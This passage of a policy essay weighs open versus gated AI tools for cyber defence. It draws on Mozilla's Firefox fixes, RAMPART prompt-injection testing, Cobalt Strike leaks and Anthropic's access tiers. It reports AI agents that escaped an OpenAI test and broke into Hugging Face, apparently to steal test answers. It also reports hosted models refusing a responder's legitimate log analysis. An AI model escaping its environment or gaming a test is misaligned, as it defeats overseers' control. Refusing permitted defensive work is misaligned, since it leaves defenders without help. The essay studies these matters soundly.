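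### Mozilla's results with Firefox

The process can work well for a project with enough staff, as it has at Mozilla. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Opus 4.6 had earlier helped Mozilla fix 22 in Firefox 148.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that security has been "offensively-dominant" until now. An attacker could put months of expert work into finding a single flaw, but defenders couldn't search everything as thoroughly. If machines can cheaply find any flaw a human expert could, attackers lose that advantage. Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all.

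Ross Anderson gave the example of a program with a million rare bugs. Mozilla is betting that AI could help defenders find nearly all the bugs in a program like that. Finding 271 flaws at once shows that AI greatly improved the search, but not how many flaws are left, and Mozilla says it is still finding more. The company also warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, in which case new flaws might appear as fast as defenders fix old ones.

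Mozilla's later engineering account, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, lists 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla bases these ratings on how a program crashes and doesn't usually build an exploit to confirm them. Because Firefox has several layers of defence, an attacker would normally need to combine more than one flaw.

Fixing the flaws took a lot of work. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, up from about 20 to 30 a month in 2025. More than 100 people contributed code. Mozilla had also built a system to remove duplicates, sort the findings and track each repair, on top of tools it already used for fuzzing. It says other projects could reuse the part that directs the model, but would have to build the rest around their own code. A volunteer project could therefore run the same model on its program and still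 be unable to handle the results.

Mozilla's experience suggests that defenders can avoid some of this work by designing software to block whole types of attack. The model repeatedly tried to break out of the browser's protected area using a trick that human researchers had reported in earlier years. Every attempt failed because Mozilla had responded to those reports by changing Firefox's design to block that type of attack.

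### Installing the fix

Once a fix exists, people still have to install it. The telecommunications company Verizon studies this each year in its *Data Breach Investigations Report*. The 2026 edition covers more than 13,000 organisations and looks at flaws that CISA lists as already under attack. CyberScoop reports that the organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fully fix a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days.

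The security company Qualys supplied some of Verizon's data. Its *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of the affected copies of software were still unfixed 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, and that about 9% had no prospect of being fixed soon. In the invented example, 53% of the computers are still unfixed on day 28, but all are fixed by day 60. Real defenders therefore fix more in the first 28 days but leave some computers unfixed indefinitely. If 9% stayed unfixed for a year, they alone would add about 33 days to the average exposure, which is more than the example's total average of 25.2 days.

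According to Abbasi, organisations closed more flaws in 2025 than ever before, but the number of affected copies had grown nearly eightfold in four years, to 527 million. He concludes that only automated repair, which Qualys sells, can keep up. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers also blame the growing backlog more than attackers' use of AI, though they expect new models to make the problem worse. A tool that finds more flaws adds to this backlog unless it also speeds up repairs.

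AI also gives defenders less time to install a fix, because the fix shows attackers where the flaw was and AI can help them exploit it sooner. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the public identifier of a known flaw and the record of the code change that repaired it, and the model wrote working exploits by itself. This used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, but one of the harder exploits took the model less than a day and cost under $2,000. If attackers in the invented example were ready on day 1, the average exposure would be 29 days. The studies of published exploit code found similar time pressure before such models existed. Anthropic advises software makers to ship fixes sooner and users to turn on automatic updates wherever they can.

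### RAMPART and PyRIT

Some AI safety tools avoid much of this delay because the people who run them can also fix the weaknesses they find. In May 2026 Microsoft published RAMPART, which tests AI agents for weaknesses such as prompt injection and builds on PyRIT, Microsoft's earlier tool for sending hostile prompts. Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* explains that a developer writes a test describing an attack, and RAMPART reruns it whenever the agent's code changes. Because the same attack may fail once and succeed the next time, the developer can run a test many times and set a required pass rate.

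Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI Red Team, told Help Net Security that the company's incident responders had used RAMPART to generate 100 variants of one reported weakness. Engineers then applied protections and tested them against all the variants. He said work that would have taken Microsoft's experts weeks now took hours.

That figure comes from Microsoft. It compares the time RAMPART took with an estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken, and the article has no details that outsiders could use to check it. Microsoft's engineers also knew the agent and could change it themselves. Other developers have to write their own connections to RAMPART and supply their own test data, so their first use would probably take longer.

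An attacker could also generate 100 variants of a known trick, but developers can run RAMPART before they release an agent. If they host the agent, they can protect every user with a single update.

### The dual-use gap

Most organisations don't have engineering teams as large as Mozilla's or Microsoft's. Some critics therefore worry about a "dual-use gap" between the good and the harm that the same AI capability can do. They argue that the gap widens as models improve, and that the good doesn't offset the harm, because large companies get better defences while schools, small firms and volunteer projects mainly get better-equipped attackers.

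Total losses from attacks can fall even when one group of defenders is worse off. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that large companies lose 70 units a year to attacks and small organisations lose 30. A new AI tool halves the large companies' losses to 35, but attackers who use it raise the small organisations' losses by half, to 45. Total losses fall from 100 to 80, so the tool passes the defence-dominant test.

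Advocates of openness reply that free tools are the ones small organisations can afford. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company could spend $50,000 or $75,000 searching a large program with Claude and get little useful information. Brunson has an interest in the comparison because his employer publishes a free alternative. But the difference in price matters to open-source projects, which NYU Tandon's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big* describes as having limited computing budgets.

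The reply is convincing for a small software project that has someone to run the tool and handle the findings. It is less convincing for a school or clinic, which uses software that other people wrote and can't repair it. These organisations benefit when somebody else fixes a shared component, though they still have to receive and install the update. Andrew Carney, who ran the AI Cyber Challenge for DARPA, points out that equipment makers often build open-source packages into their products, so repairs to those packages can help even makers that refuse to deal with his teams. A content filter doesn't spread this way, because each small site has to run one itself or pay a company to do it.

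## Does restricted access serve defenders better?

Publishing a safety tool gives it to attackers as well as defenders. Developers who choose gated access hope to avoid this by vetting each user first. To work, the vetting must keep attackers out and still admit the defenders who need the tool. It can fail, as it did with Cobalt Strike, a testing tool more than ten years old.

### Cobalt Strike

Testers use Cobalt Strike, which dates from 2012 and was bought by the security company Fortra in 2020, to simulate intrusions on clients' networks. Buyers go through vetting, but criminals obtained older versions, cracked their protections and shared the copies. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* describes criminals downloading them from illegal marketplaces.

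In 2021 attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's public health service. According to Microsoft, they took over more than 80% of its IT system and forced an organisation of over 100,000 people offline. Microsoft also says that hackers used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years. TechTarget reports Microsoft's finding that ransomware families associated with these copies were linked to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries.

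Vetting can easily fail when customers receive the program itself, because any of them may let a copy leak. Suppose each customer has a 1% chance per year of doing so. With 50 customers, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 40%. With 200 customers, it is about 87%. A seller who admits more defenders therefore makes a leak more likely, and a single leak may supply every criminal who wants the program.

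In 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that healthcare organisations use to share information about threats, began acting against the cracked copies. *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools*, published by Microsoft, explains that the company's digital crimes unit usually disrupted the servers controlling one family of malware, but this time set out to remove the illegal copies themselves. The partners have seized more than 200 domains. Bob Erdman of Fortra told Cybersecurity Dive that the domains were "generally under U.S. jurisdiction", since the seizures went through US courts.

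Police in several countries joined in through an operation called Morpheus, led by Britain's National Crime Agency. In July 2024 they flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 of them. Fortra reported in early 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies of its security-testing tool, Cobalt Strike, seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. The average time between detecting a server running an unauthorised copy and taking it down had dropped to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

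These figures come from the company that sells the product, and they count copies that investigators could see. Some criminals may have hidden their copies better or switched to another attack framework, so the number of victims may have fallen by less than 80%. Even so, the campaign suggests that a seller can partly restore control after a leak, with help from courts and police.

Finding and shutting down servers would not work against every kind of tool. Investigators can find cracked copies of Cobalt Strike because the program controls hacked computers through servers on the internet, which providers can shut down. Someone who obtained a leaked safety filter could practise against it on a private computer, without using any such server.

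### Admission to Project Glasswing

AI companies can let others use a model without giving them a copy. Members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing use Claude Mythos Preview, the company's flaw-finding model, by sending requests through Anthropic or a cloud provider. They don't receive the weights, so they can't lose them. An attacker who gained access by deception would have only an account, which Anthropic could close.

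The programme began on 7 April 2026 with 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After that, members pay $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source organisations. It therefore committed up to 25 times as much in credits as in cash, although the slowest part of the work is checking and repairing flaws. The credits can also help with this, since members use the model to write patches.

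In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that it chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet security requirements before it got access. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those admitted, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

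This is a sensible way to allocate a small number of places, because repairing widely used code also protects people outside the programme. But Anthropic itself wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if that meant only 200,000, the programme's membership of about 200 would equal one in a thousand of them.

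In a weblog post about the launch, the developer Simon Willison welcomed the money but saw bad news for "those of us who are not trusted partners" (Willison). Organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Several launch partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security services, so early access to the model could also help them against competitors that don't have it.

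Anthropic restricted the model because it believed no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. It also expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months of June 2026, and thought they might release them without such safeguards. If that forecast is right, the head start that the restriction gives members might end between December 2026 and June 2027.

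Defenders who rely on a restricted model can also lose access because of a decision by someone other than its maker. During the summer, the US government temporarily suspended all access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, through an export control directive. Even a short suspension could matter to a hospital under attack. By late August, Anthropic was widening access to Mythos 5 through security companies' products and had set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers (ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026)).

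### Anthropic's three tiers of access

While Glasswing served large organisations, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security professionals. Anthropic merged the two on 6 October 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cyber work because the same abilities can help someone repair a flaw or exploit it. Approved users get fewer blocks, depending on their tier.

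| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | A few days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only, such as security-testing firms | The above, plus attacks on systems they have permission to test | A few weeks |
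| Specialized Access | A small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight software | Work with the fewest blocks | Case by case, with the US government |

The checks become stricter in the higher tiers. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, the first tier requires proof of identity, and the second requires company verification and a phishing-resistant login. Glasswing members move into the third.

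The new programme partly addresses the complaint about Glasswing, because volunteer maintainers and independent researchers can now apply. But independent researchers still can't do authorised attack testing, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* limits the scheme to paying customers. A charity without a security team may have nobody who qualifies.

Anthropic tested the tiers with 10 challenges that involve planning and carrying out a multi-stage attack. Opus 5.5 tried each challenge five times under each set of safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results for ordinary users and the first two tiers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards.

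| Access | Attempts blocked, out of 50 | Attacks completed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

At the Red Team level, the safeguards made almost no difference to the model's success on these challenges. Anthropic was therefore relying on its vetting of the organisation and on monitoring afterwards, though some real-time blocks remain, for instance on deploying ransomware. Under Defense Access, all four attempts that got past the blocks succeeded. Counting blocked attempts, an impostor would need about 12 attempts for each success, though repeated blocks might attract attention.

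The test measures how well the tiers stop attacks but not how often they block legitimate work, which matters just as much to a defender. An incident responder has to show the model real attack commands, and a low score on attack challenges doesn't show that the safeguards will let those commands through.

Monitoring also raises privacy concerns. Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse, but a company investigating a break-in may not want its passwords and customer records to leave its own network. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control. Until then, it exempts organisations already approved to use certain models with no data retention, which protects their privacy but leaves Anthropic less data to inspect.

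### OpenAI's vetted access and Daybreak

OpenAI also decides which security researchers and organisations can use its more capable models for defence. In June 2026, Axios described this as a similar two-tier system, already in use while Anthropic was still working on a formal one for Mythos 5. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, it said it would use a programme called Daybreak to expand access and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards.

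Both companies sell the model and also decide who counts as a defender. They have good reason to vet carefully, since an attack through an approved account would embarrass them, but they also gain when large customers sign up. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might be ideal for such work in the medium term. Six months later, Anthropic was still reviewing applicants itself, and the US government was involved only in the highest tier.

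### Reported results

Glasswing members found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software found about 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were rated high or critical severity. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because the figures come from a survey of a limited number of members, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

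That estimate is uncertain. The survey produced 33 reports, and the organisations sorted their findings differently. Members with impressive results may also have been more willing to reply, so extrapolating from their figures to the other members could make the total too high.

Punto Informatico reports just over 9,300 patches so far, or about 7% of the flaws. Some members may have fixed flaws without reporting it, but the gap between flaws found and flaws patched resembles the one in Anthropic's open-source work, where volunteers could not keep up with the reports. When Anthropic (2026) introduced a further defence programme on 8 October, it acknowledged that the partners had found many flaws but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

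Finding many flaws shows that the model is useful to the people who have it, but not that restricting it was better than releasing it. With open release, more defenders could have searched their code for flaws, but so could more attackers. To show that restriction was better, Anthropic would need to estimate how many attacks it prevented and compare that with how many attacks excluded organisations suffered because they lacked the model.

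Some of the benefit reaches people outside the programme. Cisco, a member, published the specification for a testing system similar to the one it uses. Anthropic shares some of the software its partners used with Mythos Preview, but only with qualifying security teams that ask for it. The October programme also includes OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects regular free scans by Anthropic's strongest models. Maintainers who sign up receive findings and proposed patches, but not unrestricted use of the model. This looks like a good arrangement for a project whose code is already public, but it is less useful to an organisation that needs to investigate a break-in on its own network.

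### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open AI models, had to investigate a break-in of this kind in July 2026. The intruders were AI agents that had escaped from a test at OpenAI. According to a Hugging Face summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents were apparently trying to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face did not know this when it began its investigation.

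The organisation's own system for spotting unusual activity, which uses language models to sort security alerts, had flagged the intrusion. Staff then had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions to work out the order of events, find which passwords and access keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first sent this material to leading commercial models over the internet. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. A later report from the company identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Before the attack, an Anthropic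 manager had already told Axios that Fable 5's safeguards might turn away some legitimate security work.

Hugging Face staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data and the stolen passwords on the company's systems.

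Some accounts of the incident give GLM-5.2 a larger role than Hugging Face does. Fortune (2026) and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) both wrote that Hugging Face used it to detect the attack. An article for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, said the model succeeded in "defusing the danger". Hugging Face credits the model only with analysing the log. It doesn't name the models in its alarm system, and it describes closing the flaws, rebuilding machines and replacing passwords as separate work. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack and reconstructing it with open-source models when the two companies made contact.

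The incident shows that safeguards on a hosted model can lock out a legitimate defender at a bad moment, and that an open-weight model was good enough for this investigation. It doesn't show how often such lockouts happen. Hugging Face didn't report comparing GLM-5.2, the Chinese model it used, with other open models, so another model might also have worked.

The case also doesn't show that verified access would have failed. The Cyber Verification Program already existed and covered Opus models, but Hugging Face doesn't mention applying to it in its disclosure. In October, Anthropic introduced a Defense Access tier that covers incident investigation and malware analysis, the work Hugging Face needed to do. However, its review takes a few days, and the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, so a company that applied after discovering an intruder might not get an answer until the intruder had gone.

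Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an incident. An organisation could also prepare by getting verified access to a supplier's model in advance, but it would still depend on the supplier and might have to send sensitive data outside its network. A local model avoids both problems but requires suitable hardware and someone who can operate it. Readers commenting under the disclosure wondered whether small organisations could afford this. One asked if a much smaller model would be enough, and another replied that GLM-5.2 could run on four compact machines at modest cost, but didn't report testing this.

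Hugging Face makes its money from open models, so the lesson suits its business. But it wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its feedback to the providers.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members include IBM, Hugging Face, Palantir, ServiceNow and Red Hat. IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity* reports that some members had earlier joined others in signing an open letter about possible bans on open-weight models. Such a ban could leave a defender in Hugging Face's position without an alternative when a hosted model refuses to help.

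The Open Secure AI Alliance is now a project of the Linux Foundation. In *AI security has to be built in the open*, the alliance promises a shared collection of models and tools that defenders can inspect, adapt and run on their own computers. It argues that much of the discussion of AI safety has focused on the model, while security also depends on the surrounding software, such as the code that grants an agent permission to act or shuts it down. Developers could publish much of this software without publishing a model that is good at attacks.

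Its first proposal out for comment is SAFE, an exchange to which organisations would confidentially report AI incidents and near misses. SAFE would warn those affected and turn repeated failures into advice for everyone while keeping the details private, an approach that resembles coordinated disclosure. Even this alliance for openness therefore sees a need to keep some security information private.

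Nvidia, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike belong to both the alliance and Glasswing, which suggests that they don't see gated and open tools as alternatives. Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told IT Brew that the alliance was the next extension of what Glasswing had been trying to do. He also warned that strangers contribute to open-source projects and some deliberately add malicious code, so users need a way to check what they are installing. He expects more projects to sign their code cryptographically. This lets users confirm that nobody has altered the code since the signer approved it, though the signer may have approved malicious code without noticing it.

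Justin Boitano, a vice-president at Nvidia, defends open development on the grounds that it allows outside scrutiny. Nvidia sells the chips that organisations need to run open models themselves, and Red Hat and IBM sell services built around open-source software. Anthropic and OpenAI earn money when defenders use their hosted models, and a good free alternative could take some of that business. Their arguments may still be right, but none of these companies is neutral on whether openness or restriction protects people better.

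### Arguments about who can get the models

Brian Williamson makes a fuller case against restriction in the CEPA article. He is a consultant whose clients have included technology companies and governments. He thinks policymakers should assume that sophisticated attackers will eventually have capable models whatever the rules are, and should ask whether defenders can get them too. In his view, restrictions will at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders behind.

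Anthropic intends Glasswing members to use such a delay to repair their systems. Williamson's argument is stronger when the people who need the time lack access. If a model stays restricted for nine months and a water company gets access after eight, the company has one month to use its advantage, while an attacker has had nine months to obtain something equivalent.

Williamson also quotes Anne Neuberger, a cybersecurity expert, who says that the first steps in attacking a network and in defending it look exactly the same. He uses this to argue against restrictions, but it is also a reason to vet users, because a developer who can't tell the purpose of a request from its content has to look at who is asking. The similarity also explains why Hugging Face's requests failed, since the safeguards responded to the content of the log and had no reliable information about the sender.

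### Release in tiers

In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose deciding how open a model should be by testing how dangerous it is. The report covers powerful open-weight models in general, but the scheme would also determine which ones defenders could run on their own machines.

1. Government AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity define threats and set risk thresholds.
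2. The developer tests the model against those thresholds before release.
3. If the model stays below them, anyone can download it. The researchers expect this to remain appropriate for most systems.
4. If it exceeds them but has clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers can download it, as happens with some medical databases.
5. Other users can work with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that gives them no direct access to the weights.

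Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier. The researchers accept that most of the world might then have no access to them.

At the moment, one company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes an equally capable one. Özcan and colleagues want common standards to end this inconsistency. Without them, a cautious developer's decision protects people only until a less cautious developer catches up. The standards would need wide international agreement to work, and the researchers acknowledge that national safety institutes have different priorities.

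Downloads for verified users also have the weakness that Cobalt Strike exposed, because each approved researcher would hold a copy and nobody could recall one that leaked. The sandbox is safer here, but like a hosted service, it takes away some of the independence that made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face. Özcan and colleagues also discuss building protection into the weights, for example by encrypting them so that only someone with a key can modify the model. They describe such methods as promising but early.

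The scheme might not work for a security team at an ordinary company. The restricted downloads are for researchers, while a team responding to a break-in needs a model immediately for practical work. The scheme could include such teams by approving them in advance and letting them keep a copy for emergencies, but this would create more copies that could leak.

Özcan and colleagues would open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed. Shapiro and Siegel's complaint about government secrecy also applies to this rule, which can overlook the harm of withholding a model. A fairer test for a defensive tool would also require evidence about the people left without it, including how many need it, what they would use instead and how long they would have to wait for approval.
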